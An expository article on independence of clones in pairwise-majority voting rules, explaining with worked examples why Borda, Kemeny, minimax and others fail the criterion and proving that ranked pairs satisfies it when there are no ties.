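# Clone independence in ranked pairs and other pairwise-majority voting methods

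## Pairwise majorities, cycles and clones

A ranked ballot lists the candidates in order of preference, so a set of ranked ballots determines the result of every two-candidate contest. For any x and y, the result comes from comparing the number of ballots with x above y to the number with y above x. Pairwise-majority voting methods choose a winner from these results alone. One such method, ranked pairs, accepts the results in order from the largest majority to the smallest, skipping any that contradicts those already accepted. Tideman (1987) introduced it in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* to address the problem that adding a near-copy, or clone, of a candidate can change who wins. Ranked pairs almost always solves this problem, but whether it does so in every election depends on how it handles contests with equal majorities.

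Tideman begins with a school election in which he, at age 12, and a girl named Michelle were nominated for class treasurer. After a quick calculation, he nominated Michelle's best friend, Charlotte. Tideman won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. The election used plurality voting, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins. Plurality ballots don't record second choices, but Tideman supposes that Michelle's voters all ranked Charlotte second and Charlotte's voters all ranked Michelle second. Without Charlotte on the ballot, Michelle would then have won by 23 to 13.

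Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency*, cite the 1934 election for governor of Oregon as an example of vote splitting. The Democrat won with 116,677 votes, while two Republicans, one of them running as an independent after losing the primary, took 95,519 and 86,923. Voters' second choices are unknown here too, so vote splitting is only a plausible explanation. Clones can also help each other. Under a rule that elects the candidate with the fewest last-place votes, a candidate gains from a clone because the two share those votes.

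### Margins and cycles

A profile is the list of all voters' rankings of the candidates. The margin of x over y, written M(x,y), is the number of voters who rank x above y minus the number who rank y above x, so M(y,x) = −M(x,y). The majority matrix is the table of all margins, with M(x,y) in row x and column y; Tideman calls it the matrix of majorities. The majority graph shows the same information as arrows, each drawn from the winner of a pairwise contest to the loser and labeled with the margin.

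A Condorcet winner is a candidate who beats every other candidate head-to-head. Michelle would have been one if Tideman's 13 voters had also ranked her above Charlotte. She would have beaten Tideman by 23 to 13 and Charlotte by 25 to 11, but still lost the plurality count. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, can also fail to elect a Condorcet winner. *BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) describes two elections where this happened, the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont, and Alaska's special congressional election of August 2022. The pairwise methods in the following sections exist largely because people wanted a rule that elects the Condorcet winner whenever there is one.

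The trouble is that there may be no Condorcet winner to elect. Holliday, Norman and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility theorems involving weakenings of expansion consistency and resoluteness in voting*, use a profile of nine voters: two rank b > a > c, three rank a > c > b, and four rank c > b > a. Six voters put b above a and three disagree, so M(b,a) = 3. Five put a above c and four disagree, so M(a,c) = 1. Seven put c above b and two disagree, so M(c,b) = 5. The majority matrix is:

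| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | −3 | 1 |
| b | 3 | 0 | −5 |
| c | −1 | 5 | 0 |

So b beats a, a beats c, and c beats b. This is a majority cycle, a closed loop of arrows in the majority graph. The cycle comes from combining the voters' rankings, since no single ranking contains one.

Cycles occur in real elections, but they are rare when many people vote. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (McCune, 2023) reports one among three candidates for a school board seat: Manigo beat Hutchinson by 48 votes, Resnick beat Manigo by 599, and Hutchinson beat Resnick by 256. Todd and Volić counted two elections without a Condorcet winner among 538 in the United States, 14 among 1,070 Scottish council elections and none among 328 Australian ones. *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox* reports no robust evidence of a cycle in 253 electoral polls from 59 countries.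 By contrast, only 73.62% of 22,309 polls on a free online voting service had a Condorcet winner, and those that did were small, with 33 ballots on average. Some of the others may have had a tie at the top rather than a cycle. Still, a committee or club has much more reason than a state to care how its voting rule handles cycles.

How strange can a majority matrix be? If every voter ranks all the candidates without ties, each voter adds either 1 or −1 to any given margin. All the margins between different candidates are therefore even when the number of voters is even, and odd when it is odd. Debord proved in 1987 that nothing else constrains them: any table with M(y,x) = −M(x,y) whose off-diagonal entries are all even, or all odd, is the majority matrix of some profile. (Oakland's margins mix odd and even because many voters left candidates unranked.)

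The proof, which Holliday and colleagues review, constructs ballots that produce the required margins. Giving a an even margin of n over b without changing any other margin takes n additional voters. Half of them rank a first, b second, and then the other candidates in some fixed order. The other half rank those other candidates in the reverse order, followed by a and then b. All n voters prefer a to b, and the two halves cancel on every other pair. This step is repeated for each arrow. If the target margins are odd, the construction starts with a single voter with any ranking, which leaves only even margins to build.

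Applied to the cycle above with a starting voter a > b > c, the recipe must add a margin of 4 for b over a and 6 for c over b. The finished profile has eleven voters: one a > b > c, two b > a > c, three a > c > b and five c > b > a. Its margins are again 3, 1 and 5. A pairwise rule uses only the majority matrix, so it must give this election the same result as the nine-voter one. The theorem also makes counterexamples easier to find, because one can choose the margins first and construct the ballots afterwards.

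### Clone sets and independence of clones

A clone set is a group of two or more candidates, but not all of them, such that no voter ranks an outsider between two members or tied with any member. Voters may order the members differently, and one voter can rank the whole group at the top of the ballot while another ranks it at the bottom.

A voting rule takes a profile and returns one or more winners, and if there are several they tie. Tideman's criterion, independence of clones, concerns the removal of one member of a clone set from every ballot. It has two conditions:

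1. Some member of the set wins before the removal if and only if some remaining member wins after it.
2. Each outsider wins before the removal if and only if that same outsider wins after it.

If every election had exactly one winner, the second condition would be enough, since a clone wins whenever no outsider does. Ties make the first condition necessary too, because an outsider might win both before and after a clone is removed, while a clone ties with it in only one of those elections. The first condition alone is too weak because it would let the removal of a losing clone change the winner from one outsider to another. Neither condition determines which clone wins, which a stronger axiom, composition consistency, addresses.

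Berker and colleagues give a twelve-voter example in which plurality violates both conditions. Three voters rank a₁ > a₂ > b > c, two rank a₂ > a₁ > b > c, four rank b > c > a₂ > a₁, and three rank c > a₂ > a₁ > b. Here a₁ and a₂ are clones. With both on the ballot, b wins with four first places. Without a₂, a₁ wins with five. Removing one clone therefore changes the winner from b, which is outside the clone set, to a member of the set.

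A stronger condition would require that removing any losing candidate leave the winner unchanged. Cycles make this impossible for any rule that follows the majority when only two candidates remain. Suppose the rule elects a in the nine-voter cycle. If c, whom a beats, is removed, b defeats a. The same argument applies if the rule elects b or c. Zavist and Tideman (1989), in *Complete Independence of Clones in the Ranked Pairs Rule*, therefore present independence of clones as a weaker version of this condition that some practical rules can meet.

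The word "clone" suggests that the candidates are alike, which reflects a spatial model in which voters place candidates at points in a space of attributes and prefer the nearer ones. If several candidates occupy the same point, no voter will rank any other candidate between them. Zavist and Tideman argue that an attractive rule should not let the winner's location depend on how many candidates stand at each location.

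The converse does not hold, as they admit, because candidates can be clones without being close together. Put candidates p, q and r at positions 0, 4 and 10 on a left–right line. A voter at 6 is 2 away from q, 4 from r and 6 from p, and so ranks r between the other two. Only voters between 5 and 7 do this. If there are no voters in that range, p and q satisfy the definition of clones despite being well apart. One can conclude from the ballots only that p and q could be arbitrarily close.

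The opposite problem is probably more common in practice. Two near-identical candidates stop being clones if even one voter ranks an outsider between them, so Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, considers perfect clones unlikely in any large political election. They are more likely when the candidates are not people. Berker and colleagues mention drafts of a text, where anyone can submit a near-duplicate, and rankings of AI models, where a developer can enter a second version with slightly different fine-tuning.

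### What a clone does to the majority matrix

Every voter has all the members of a clone set on the same side of any given outsider. The members therefore have identical margins against that outsider. The twelve-voter profile gives this matrix:

| | a₁ | a₂ | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | 0 | −6 | 4 | −2 |
| a₂ | 6 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| b | −4 | −4 | 0 | 6 |
| c | 2 | 2 | −6 | 0 |

Both clones beat b by 4 and lose to c by 2. Adding a₂ to an election that already contains a₁ duplicates a₁'s row and column in the margin matrix, and the only new information is the margin of 6 between the clones. With a larger clone set, the margins between clones form a square block on the diagonal of the matrix.

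That block can take any form that satisfies the parity condition. Debord's recipe gives one profile for an election in which a single candidate stands in for the whole clone set, and another for an election among the clones alone. If one profile has fewer voters, adding pairs of voters with exactly opposite rankings makes the numbers equal without changing any margin. Each ballot in the first profile is then matched with one in the second, and the clones replace the stand-in in the order given on the second ballot. The first profile determines every margin involving an outsider, and the second determines the block.

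In particular, the block can contain a cycle whose margins are larger than any margin outside it. Suppose three voters rank a > b > c, three b > c > a and three c > a > b, which makes a cycle with all three margins equal to 3. Now add a candidate z, whom five of the nine voters put last and four put first. The candidates a, b and c are clones, and each beats z by 1, so z would lose if only one of them stood. When all three stand, each clone loses to another clone by 3, while z loses to each of them by only 1. A rule that compares candidates by the size of their defeats could therefore elect z.

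Tideman concluded from a similar five-candidate example that the depth of a cycle among clones must not affect whether a clone or an outsider wins. A rule cannot meet this requirement by first identifying the clones from the margins. If one voter ranks x > z > y and another ranks y > z > x, both x and y have a margin of zero against z, as clones could, although both voters rank z between them. Another profile with the same matrix does have x and y as clones. A pairwise rule must treat the two profiles alike, so it can be independent of clones only if it keeps every block of candidates with equal margins against each outsider from affecting the outsiders, whether or not the candidates in the block are clones on the ballots.

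### Two kinds of tie, and four more properties

Zavist and Tideman distinguish two kinds of tie in pairwise contests. A zero margin occurs when as many voters prefer x to y as prefer y to x, so a procedure such as ranked pairs has no direction for the arrow between them. Equal margins occur when two different contests are each won by the same number of votes, so the margins don't determine which arrow the procedure takes first.

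An odd number of voters who rank everyone strictly can never produce a zero margin. Equal margins are harder to avoid. Nine such voters can produce margins of only five sizes (1, 3, 5, 7 and 9), and four candidates make six pairs, so at least two pairs must tie. In large political elections this sort of coincidence is rare, and Holliday (2025), in *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method*, sets it aside on the ground that almost every such election has margins that all differ. Exact clones upset that reasoning, since each of them has the same margin against any given outsider. In the twelve-voter matrix the ties at 4 and at 2 are there because a₁ and a₂ are clones, and they would be there with twelve million voters. (The tie at 6, between a₂ over a₁ and b over c, is an accident.)

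Ties are also why a voting rule must be allowed several winners. With one voter each for a > b > c, b > c > a and c > a > b, the three candidates are in the same position, so any anonymous and neutral rule must declare all three tied. A rule is anonymous if shuffling the ballots among the voters does not change the winners, and neutral if swapping two candidates on every ballot swaps their results.

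Besides independence of clones and the election of a Condorcet winner whenever there is one, Tideman wanted monotonicity and resolvability. Monotonicity, which he calls non-negative responsiveness, means that moving a winner up on one ballot, with the other candidates' order unchanged, cannot make that winner lose. Resolvability means that adding a single ballot could make any given candidate in a tie the sole winner. This rules out treating every cycle as a tie. In the nine-voter cycle, one extra ballot can shift each margin by only 1, so c would still beat b and b would still beat a.

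## How the earlier pairwise rules fail when candidates are cloned

Tideman checked 13 existing voting rules against these properties. Eight use only the majority matrix, and seven of those fail independence of clones. The eighth, the Schwartz set, passes but declares a tie whenever there is a cycle at the top. Of the other five, only instant-runoff voting passes, because an eliminated clone's votes go to another clone. However, it does not always elect the Condorcet winner.

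### Rules that count every opponent

Most of the failures appear in one election with 48 voters. Nine voters rank v > w > x > y > z, eight rank w > v > x > z > y, fifteen rank x > z > y > w > v, and sixteen rank y > z > v > w > x. Every ballot has v next to w and y next to z, so there are two pairs of clones. The majority matrix is:

| | x | y | z | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 16 | 16 | −18 | −18 |
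| y | −16 | 0 | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| z | −16 | −2 | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| v | 18 | −14 | −14 | 0 | 2 |
| w | 18 | −14 | −14 | −2 | 0 |

Apart from the two narrow contests between clones, this is a three-way cycle. Both v and w beat x by 18, x beats both y and z by 16, and both y and z beat v and w by 14.

The Borda rule gives a candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it on each ballot. The row sums of the matrix put the candidates in the same order as their Borda points. The sums are −8 for v, −12 for w, −4 for x, 14 for y and 10 for z, so y wins. Removing w eliminates x's 18-vote loss to w, which raises x's sum to 14, and y's 14-vote win over w, which lowers y's sum to 0, so x now wins. Neither x nor y is a clone of w, so this violates the second condition of independence of clones.

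The Borda rule counts each clone as a separate opponent, so candidates gain from extra copies of anyone they beat. A candidate gains most reliably from adding a slightly worse copy of themselves. If every voter ranks x′ immediately below x, then x gains a point on every ballot, while x's rivals gain one only on the ballots that rank them above x.

Two other rules that build on Borda fail in the same election. Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. This election has no Condorcet winner with or without w, so removing w again changes the winner from y to x. Nanson's rule eliminates every candidate whose row sum is negative, recalculates the sums and repeats. With all five candidates, it eliminates v, w and x, and then y beats z by 2. Without w, it eliminates v and z, and then x beats y by 16.

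Copeland's rule elects the candidate who wins the most contests, whatever the margins. In the full election, y wins three, v, x and z win two each, and w wins one. Without w, y has one fewer victory and ties with x on two. A simplified version of Dodgson's rule adds up the margins of each candidate's defeats and elects the candidate with the smallest total, which is y with 16. If z, a clone of y, withdraws, v's total drops from 28 to 14 and v wins instead of y.

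Kemeny's rule, which Tideman calls Condorcet's rule, considers every possible order of the candidates. It scores an order by adding the margins of each candidate over everyone lower down, counting defeats as negative, and elects the candidate at the top of the best order. Since the three groups form a cycle, any order that keeps each group together must go against one of its three links. The best order sacrifices the link with the smallest total margin, and the number of clones affects those totals:

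| Candidates | v and w over x | x over y and z | y and z over v and w | Best order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v, w, x, y, z | 36 | 32 | 56 | y > z > v > w > x | 64 |
| v, x, y, z | 18 | 32 | 28 | x > y > z > v | 44 |
| v, x, y | 18 | 16 | 14 | v > x > y | 20 |

Tideman compares the first election with the last, removing w and z together, but removing w alone already breaks the criterion. The winner changes from y to x to v across the three elections, although no voter changes their preferences.

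### Minimax and cycles of three clones

Minimax elects the candidate whose largest defeat is smallest. Losing to two copies of an opponent is therefore no worse than losing to one, which avoids the problem with Borda and Kemeny. Minimax is also safe for pairs of clones, because whichever clone wins or ties the contest between them has the same largest defeat as it would have alone, and the outsiders' largest defeats don't change.

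With three clones, every one of them can lose to another. Tideman's example has 27 voters:

- Six rank w > x > y > z, five x > y > w > z, and four y > w > x > z.
- Five rank z > w > x > y, four z > x > y > w, and three z > y > w > x.

Here w, x and y are clones. w beats x by 9, x beats y by 13, and y beats w by 5. Each also beats z by 3. The largest defeats are therefore 5 for w, 9 for x, 13 for y and 3 for z, so minimax elects z even though z loses every contest. If w withdraws, x beats both remaining candidates and wins.

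This is worse than choosing badly within a cycle that already existed, because w would have been the Condorcet winner if it had stood alone against z. Minimax always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but there is none once w is replaced by clones that beat one another in a cycle.

### The Schwartz set

One possible remedy is to exclude candidates like z before comparing defeats. A set of candidates is undominated if nobody outside it beats anyone inside it. The Schwartz set, which Tideman calls GOCHA, contains the members of every undominated set that contains no smaller one. In the 27-voter election, it consists of w, x and y.

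*Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) gives an equivalent definition, taken from Schwartz, that makes it easier to see why clones do no harm. A candidate x belongs to the Schwartz set unless some y can reach x by a chain of victories and x has no chain back to y. If a chain between two outsiders passes through a clone and that clone withdraws, another clone can take its place, because clones have the same results against every outsider. Removing a clone therefore cannot change which outsiders belong to the set. It can change which clones belong, but not whether any of them do.

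The drawback is that the rule ignores the size of each victory. In a three-way cycle, it produces a tie even if one candidate lost by a single vote and the other two lost by landslides. Holliday and Pacuit point out that every anonymous and neutral rule based only on who beats whom, including Copeland's, must produce this tie.

The ties can also be large. When no margin is zero, the Schwartz set is the same as the Smith set, the smallest group whose members all beat everyone outside it. Holliday and Pacuit estimated that in very large electorates where every ranking is equally likely, this set contains an average of 1.17 candidates out of 3, 4.68 out of 10 and 22.94 out of 30. They regard this model as a worst case for ties, and real electorates should produce fewer. But a rule that often leaves most of a long candidate list tied needs a second rule to choose the winner.

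Tideman considered using minimax for that second step, applying it only within the Schwartz set. This works in the 27-voter election, where it elects w, and x if w withdraws. It fails in another election with 27 voters, in which v, w and x are clones:

| | y | z | v | w | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 0 | 5 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| z | −5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| v | 3 | −1 | 0 | 9 | −7 |
| w | 3 | −1 | −9 | 0 | 11 |
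| x | 3 | −1 | 7 | −11 | 0 |

Each clone beats y by 3, y beats z by 5, and z beats each clone by 1. A chain of victories therefore leads from each candidate to every other, so the Schwartz set contains all five. The largest defeats are 7 for v, 9 for w, 11 for x, 3 for y and 5 for z, so minimax elects y. If v withdraws, w's largest defeat is its one-vote loss to z, and w wins.

Tideman describes the clones as forming a deep cycle among themselves and a shallow one with y and z. Minimax compares defeats from both cycles as if they meant the same thing. (Ranked pairs elects v here.)

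### Merging clones first

A more direct approach would be to search the ballots for clones, hold a contest among them and eliminate all but the winner. Any rule could then decide the rest of the election. The search requires the ballots because the majority matrix doesn't always reveal which candidates are clones.

Tideman rejects a preliminary search for clones because it lacks what he calls coherence. Under the rules he considers, the result depends only on the share of voters who cast each kind of ballot, so each election can be pictured as a point in a space of shares, with each candidate winning in some region. A preliminary search applies one procedure where it finds clones and another where it doesn't, which gives the boundaries between the winning regions what he calls ragged edges.

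The first 27-voter election shows how severe this problem can be. Suppose minimax decides both the contest among the clones and the final contest. Then w wins among w, x and y, and beats z in the final. Now multiply every group of voters by a million, so that w beats z by three million votes. If one voter changes their ballot from w > x > y > z to w > x > z > y, z separates x from y on that ballot, and the election no longer contains any clones. Minimax then compares all four candidates and elects z, whose largest defeat is still smaller than anyone else's.

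A single ballot can decide a close election under any rule, but here the election isn't close, and one voter in 27 million still changes the winner by moving z from last place to second-last. Tideman makes the same complaint about rules, such as Black's, that look for a Condorcet winner and use an unrelated method if there isn't one. A more recent method from Berker and colleagues, which uses a tree to merge clones, loses monotonicity for a related reason: changing one ballot can change which candidates are clones.

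### Cloning on purpose

Tideman did not think minimax's failures were a serious practical problem. They require a cycle among clones and an unusual pattern of margins, which he considered extremely improbable. He suggested that for most electorates a simpler rule might be worth the small loss of clone independence. But the people who nominate candidates may be trying to create that pattern.

*Cloning in Elections* (Elkind, Faliszewski and Slinko, 2014) studies a campaign manager who adds clones to make a chosen candidate win or tie for first place. Voters rank all the clones of a candidate together, but the manager cannot control the order within each group, so a plan might work for every order the voters could choose or only for some.

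Under minimax, also called maximin, a cloning plan works for some ordering of the clones whenever no rival beats the chosen candidate on every ballot. The manager clones the stronger rivals and hopes that the clones form cycles. With n voters and n clones of a rival, the worst pattern for the clones has the first voter rank them a₁ > a₂ > … > aₙ, the second a₂ > … > aₙ > a₁, and so on. Each clone then loses to the one before it in the cycle on all ballots except one.

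The manager needs fewer clones when the chosen candidate has more support. If that candidate gets s votes in its worst contest, the manager needs n/s clones of each stronger rival, rounded up. In the first 27-voter election, z gets 12 votes in every contest, and 27/12 rounds up to three, the number Tideman used. A candidate who is not already winning always gets less than half the vote in its worst contest, so the manager always needs at least three clones of each stronger rival. This agrees with Tideman's result that pairs of clones are safe.

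An algorithm can find the cheapest such plan in time proportional to the size of the input, but no plan is certain to succeed. If all the voters rank the clones in the same order, the favorite clone does only as well as the original would have done.

Elkind and colleagues also simulated voters who order the clones at random. They tested the most demanding case, in which every clone loses to some other clone on all but at most one ballot. With five voters, this happened once in a million trials for 20 clones and three times in a million for 50. With seven voters, it never happened.

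An ordinary cycle among three clones is much more likely. Holliday and Pacuit's average Smith set size of 1.17 implies a cycle in 8% to 9% of large three-candidate elections with random rankings, since the Smith set contains either one candidate or all three. But random rankings also produce small margins, typically around the square root of the number of voters, or about 1,000 votes for a million voters. A cycle with margins this small could let an outsider win under minimax only if the outsider's largest defeat were even smaller.

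Tideman's judgment seems reasonable for large electorates with no strong views about the clones. It is less convincing for a committee, where a few votes can be a large share of the total, or for voters who care a lot about the differences between clones. Holliday and Pacuit also distrust this kind of argument, because nobody knows the true distribution of ballots and improbable failures do occur, as in Burlington.

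Under Copeland's rule, the manager can sometimes be certain of success, however voters order the clones. One candidate covers another if it beats that candidate and everyone that candidate beats. Elkind and colleagues proved that, with an odd number of voters, cloning can make a losing candidate c win exactly when nobody covers c. The manager first clones c, which lowers the score of everyone c beats, and then makes many clones of the candidates c beats. The best clone of c beats all of them, while each rival who beats c loses to at least one of these groups of clones. Adding candidate w to the 48-voter election has a similar effect, giving y another victory and turning y's tie with x into an outright win.

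A Condorcet winner covers every other candidate, so this method cannot defeat one. With an even number of voters, pairwise ties mean that some candidates cannot be made to win even though no one covers them.

Finding the cheapest plan under Copeland's rule is NP-hard when every clone costs the same, so no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases. The proof turns a known hard puzzle into an election. The puzzle is to decide, given 3K objects and a list of three-object sets, whether some K of the sets cover every object. In the election, each object is a candidate one point ahead of c, and each set is a candidate the manager could clone. Cloning a set gives one point to c and one to every object outside the set.

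The manager can add at most K clones, and c needs a point from every clone to catch two other candidates who are K points ahead. Each object must therefore miss at least one point, which happens only if the K cloned sets cover all the objects. Elkind and colleagues say that the problem is hard even for an odd number of voters, but their construction uses tied contests, which an odd number of strict rankings cannot produce. If the number of clones is unlimited and the number of voters is odd, the manager only has to check whether anyone covers c, which is quick.

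## Ranked pairs and its proof for elections without ties (1987)

Minimax can elect an outsider because it compares the outsider's small defeats with the large defeats that clones inflict on one another. Ranked pairs compares a result only with other results in the same cycle, and any result it rejects is the weakest, or tied for weakest, in some cycle. Tideman mentions that Zavist, later his co-author, defined an equivalent procedure at about the same time.

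### Two versions of the algorithm

Suppose for now that no margin is zero and that it makes no difference which of two contests with equal margins comes first. Tideman describes the rule as a process of eliminating rankings:

1. List every possible ranking of the candidates.
2. Take the contests one at a time, from the largest margin to the smallest.
3. If at least one ranking still on the list puts the winner of the contest above the loser, cross off every ranking that doesn't. If none does, ignore the contest.
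4. After the last contest, elect the candidate at the top of the remaining ranking.

More recent papers, such as Döring, Brill and Heitzig (2025), in *The River Method*, usually describe the same rule as a way of building a graph:

1. Start with the candidates and no arrows.
2. Take the contests in the same order as before.
3. Lock the arrow from the winner to the loser, unless a path of locked arrows already leads from the loser to the winner. In that case, refuse the arrow.
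4. After the last contest, elect the candidate with no incoming arrow.

The two versions agree because, at every stage, the rankings still on the list are exactly those that fit all the locked arrows. Suppose this is true so far and the next contest is x over y. If a path of locked arrows leads from y to x, every remaining ranking has y above x, so the first version skips the contest and the second does not lock the arrow.

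If there is no such path, the new arrow creates no cycle. Any set of arrows without a cycle fits at least one ranking, which one can build by repeatedly removing a candidate with no incoming arrow and listing it next. The first version therefore crosses off every ranking with y above x, and the second locks the arrow. By the end, the locked arrows determine the order of every pair, either directly or through a path, so only one ranking is left.

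Each candidate in this final ranking beats the one directly below. If y were directly below x but had beaten x, the procedure would have left out the arrow from y to x because of a path from x down to y. That path would have to pass through a candidate ranked between them, but there is none. Every candidate except the top one therefore has an incoming arrow, so both versions elect the same winner.

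The first version is easier to reason about, but the second is much easier to carry out, since ten candidates have 3,628,800 possible rankings but only 45 pairwise contests. In the nine-voter cycle from the first section, the second version locks c over b (margin 5) and b over a (margin 3), then skips a over c (margin 1), giving the ranking c > b > a.

### Tideman's five-candidate example

The second 27-voter election, which defeated the attempt to combine minimax with the Schwartz set, is a harder test. The ballots are as follows:

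- Seven voters rank v > w > x > y > z, six rank y > z > w > x > v, and five rank z > x > v > w > y.
- Three rank z > y > v > w > x, three rank w > x > v > z > y, and three rank y > x > v > w > z.

The candidates v, w and x are clones. Five candidates have 120 possible rankings, which the procedure reduces to one:

| Contest | Margin | Action | Rankings left |
|---|---|---|---|
| w over x | 11 | lock | 60 |
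| v over w | 9 | lock | 20 |
| x over v | 7 | refuse | 20 |
| y over z | 5 | lock | 10 |
| v over y | 3 | lock | 6 |
| w over y | 3 | lock | 3 |
| x over y | 3 | lock | 1 |
| z over v, w and x | 1 each | refuse | 1 |

The procedure rejects x over v because v is already above w and w above x. It rejects z's three victories because all the clones are already above y, and y is above z. The final ranking is v > w > x > y > z. Reordering the three contests with a margin of 3 would change the intermediate counts but not the result, since all three can be locked together.

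Minimax rejects v because of its 7-vote defeat by x. Ranked pairs compares this defeat only with v's win over w and w's win over x. Both wins are larger, so it discards the defeat. The cycle among the clones affects only their order relative to each other. If each of its three margins were 100 votes larger, the ranking would be the same. If all three results were reversed, the order would be x > w > v, but all three clones would still be above y and z.

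If a single candidate c replaced the clones, c would finish in the same place. The procedure would lock y over z (5) and c over y (3), then skip z over c (1), giving c > y > z.

When v withdraws from the full election, the ranking becomes w > x > y > z, so a clone still wins. When w withdraws instead, x's 7-vote victory over v no longer contradicts anything, and the ranking becomes x > v > y > z. The remaining clones, x and v, have changed places, which independence of clones allows.

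Ranked pairs also avoids the problems that other methods had in the other elections. In the 48-voter election, it ranks v > w > x > y > z, and v still wins if w withdraws or if w and z both do. Kemeny's rule elected a different candidate in each of those three cases. In the first 27-voter election, ranked pairs gives w > x > y > z. This ranking is unaffected by the change to one ballot among 27 million that made the method of merging clones first fail.

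### Comparing whole rankings

Tideman describes ranked pairs as similar to minimax applied to rankings instead of candidates. Every ranking of a majority cycle must override at least one majority, meaning that it puts the loser of a contest above the winner. Comparing two rankings involves only the contests on which they differ. The ranking that overrides the largest majority in these contests is worse, but if both override a majority of that size, neither is worse.

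The algorithm's final ranking is better than every other. For any other ranking R, there is a contest at which the algorithm eliminated it. R overrides the majority in that contest, while the final ranking agrees with it. The two rankings agree on every earlier contest, because both fit all the arrows locked by then, and those arrows also determine the order of every pair whose arrow the algorithm refused. The contest that eliminated R is therefore the largest on which the two rankings differ, so R is worse.

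When margins are equal, several rankings may survive, each under a different tie order. The rankings that can survive are exactly those that are not worse than any other. If R is worse than R′, the algorithm treats them alike until the largest margin on which they differ, then eliminates R if both remain. If R is not worse than any other ranking, it survives when the tie order puts the contests it agrees with ahead of others with the same margin.

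Tideman's 1987 formula for this comparison is mistaken because it considers only the largest majority each ranking overrides, even if both override the same one. In the five-candidate example, v > w > x > y > z and y > z > v > w > x both override x's 7-vote win over v and nothing larger. The formula therefore treats the two rankings as equally good, which would let y tie with v. The algorithm, however, eliminates the second ranking when it reaches v over y.

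Tideman's description in words is correct, and his later proofs use the largest margin on which two rankings differ. Lamboray (2009) proved that ranked pairs selects the best rankings under the DiscriMin comparison, which refines the cruder one. Aazami and Bray (2025) likewise point out in *p-orderings* that the ranked pairs ranking keeps the largest overridden majority as small as possible, but that other rankings may do so too.

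Aazami and Bray also relate ranked pairs to Kemeny's rule. For each possible ranking, they raise the margin of every majority it overrides to a power p and add the results, then choose the ranking with the lowest total. When p is 1, this is Kemeny's rule. If all the margins are different and nonzero, a sufficiently large p gives the ranked pairs ranking, because each term is then larger than all the smaller ones combined.

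In the 48-voter election, the ranking v > w > x > y > z overrides four majorities of 14, while y > z > v > w > x overrides two majorities of 16. With p = 1, the totals are 56 and 32, so the second ranking is better. With p = 6, they are about 30.1 million and 33.6 million, so the first is better. But if v had one more clone, the first ranking would override six majorities of 14, for a total of about 45.2 million, and y would win again. For any p, enough clones can reverse the result in this way. Ranked pairs avoids this problem because no number of smaller majorities can outweigh a larger one.

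Tideman thought this strict priority might seem inappropriate, but that a rule based on the majority matrix apparently could not be independent of clones without it. Not every such rule needs it, since the Schwartz set is independent of clones and ignores the size of majorities. His claim is more plausible for rules that use margins to resolve cycles.

Giving priority to large margins can also produce a questionable winner. In a four-candidate election from Aazami and Bray, a beats c by 11, c beats d by 9, d beats a by 7, b beats c by 5, b beats d by 3, and a beats b by 1. Ranked pairs rejects only d's victory over a, because the victories of a over c and c over d are both larger, so a wins with the ranking a > b > c > d. Yet b's only defeat is by a single vote, while a loses to d by 7. Minimax would elect b, who would be the Condorcet winner if one voter who ranks a directly above b swapped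 them.

### The proof without ties

Clones have equal margins against any other candidate, so a theorem about clones cannot require all margins to differ. Tideman instead requires the majority matrix to be "differentiated apart from clones", meaning that no margin between two different candidates is zero, and that two contests have equal margins only if their winners are the same candidate or clones of each other, and the same is true of their losers. The five-candidate example meets this condition because its only equal margins are those of the three clones against y and against z.

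This formal definition is slightly too loose because it would allow three clones to form a cycle with equal margins, and the tie order would then affect their ranking. Tideman rules this out in his introduction by allowing equal margins only in contests between a clone set and some other candidate, and the proof needs that stricter condition.

For brevity, this argument assumes there is only one clone set, C. All margins are then different, except that the members of C have the same margin against any given outsider. The proof shows that the clones end up next to each other, that only one ranking survives, and that removing a clone does not change the order of the outsiders.

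Suppose a surviving ranking places clone c above clone d, with only outsiders between them. Both clones have the same results against these outsiders. Let o be the one with the largest margin for or against the clones.

If the clones beat o, moving d up to just below c changes only d's order relative to the outsiders in between. The largest majority among those pairs is d's win over o. The original ranking contradicts that majority and the new one agrees with it, so the new ranking is better. If o beats the clones, moving c down to just above d gives a better ranking for the same reason. In either case, ranked pairs cannot choose the original ranking.

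For example, take the ranking v > y > z > w > x in the five-candidate election. The clones beat y by 3 votes and lose to z by 1, so the larger margin favors the clones. Moving w up to second place restores its 3-vote win over y and overrides only z's 1-vote win over w.

Suppose two different rankings survive under different tie orders. Both keep the clones together. Consider the largest margin on which they differ. If only one contest has that margin, one ranking agrees with the majority in it and the other does not. If several contests have it, they are all between the clones and the same outsider. Each ranking puts that outsider above all the clones or below all of them, so one ranking agrees with the majority in all of these contests and the other in none. In either case, the second ranking is worse and cannot survive, so the tie order makes no difference.

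In the last step, Tideman constructs the ranking that should win after a clone withdraws and shows that no other ranking is better. A slightly shorter proof compares the full election with one in which a single clone stands in for all of C. Let S be the ranked pairs ranking of this smaller election, and let R* be the surviving ranking R of the full election with its block of clones replaced by the stand-in. Suppose R* differs from S.

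All the margins in the smaller election are different, so S is better than R*, meaning that S agrees with the largest majority on which they differ. Replacing the stand-in in S with the whole block of clones, in the same order as in R, gives an expanded ranking that differs from R only in contests that involve an outsider. The largest of these has the same margin as before. The expanded ranking agrees with that majority and R overrides it, which is impossible because R survived. So R* must be the same as S.

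The same argument applies after a clone withdraws, because the remaining clones have the same margins against the outsiders. Both elections therefore rank the outsiders in the order given by S and put the clones where S puts the stand-in. As independence of clones requires, an outsider who was first before the withdrawal is still first, and if a clone was first, one of the remaining clones is first afterward.

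### Condorcet winners, monotonicity and resolvability

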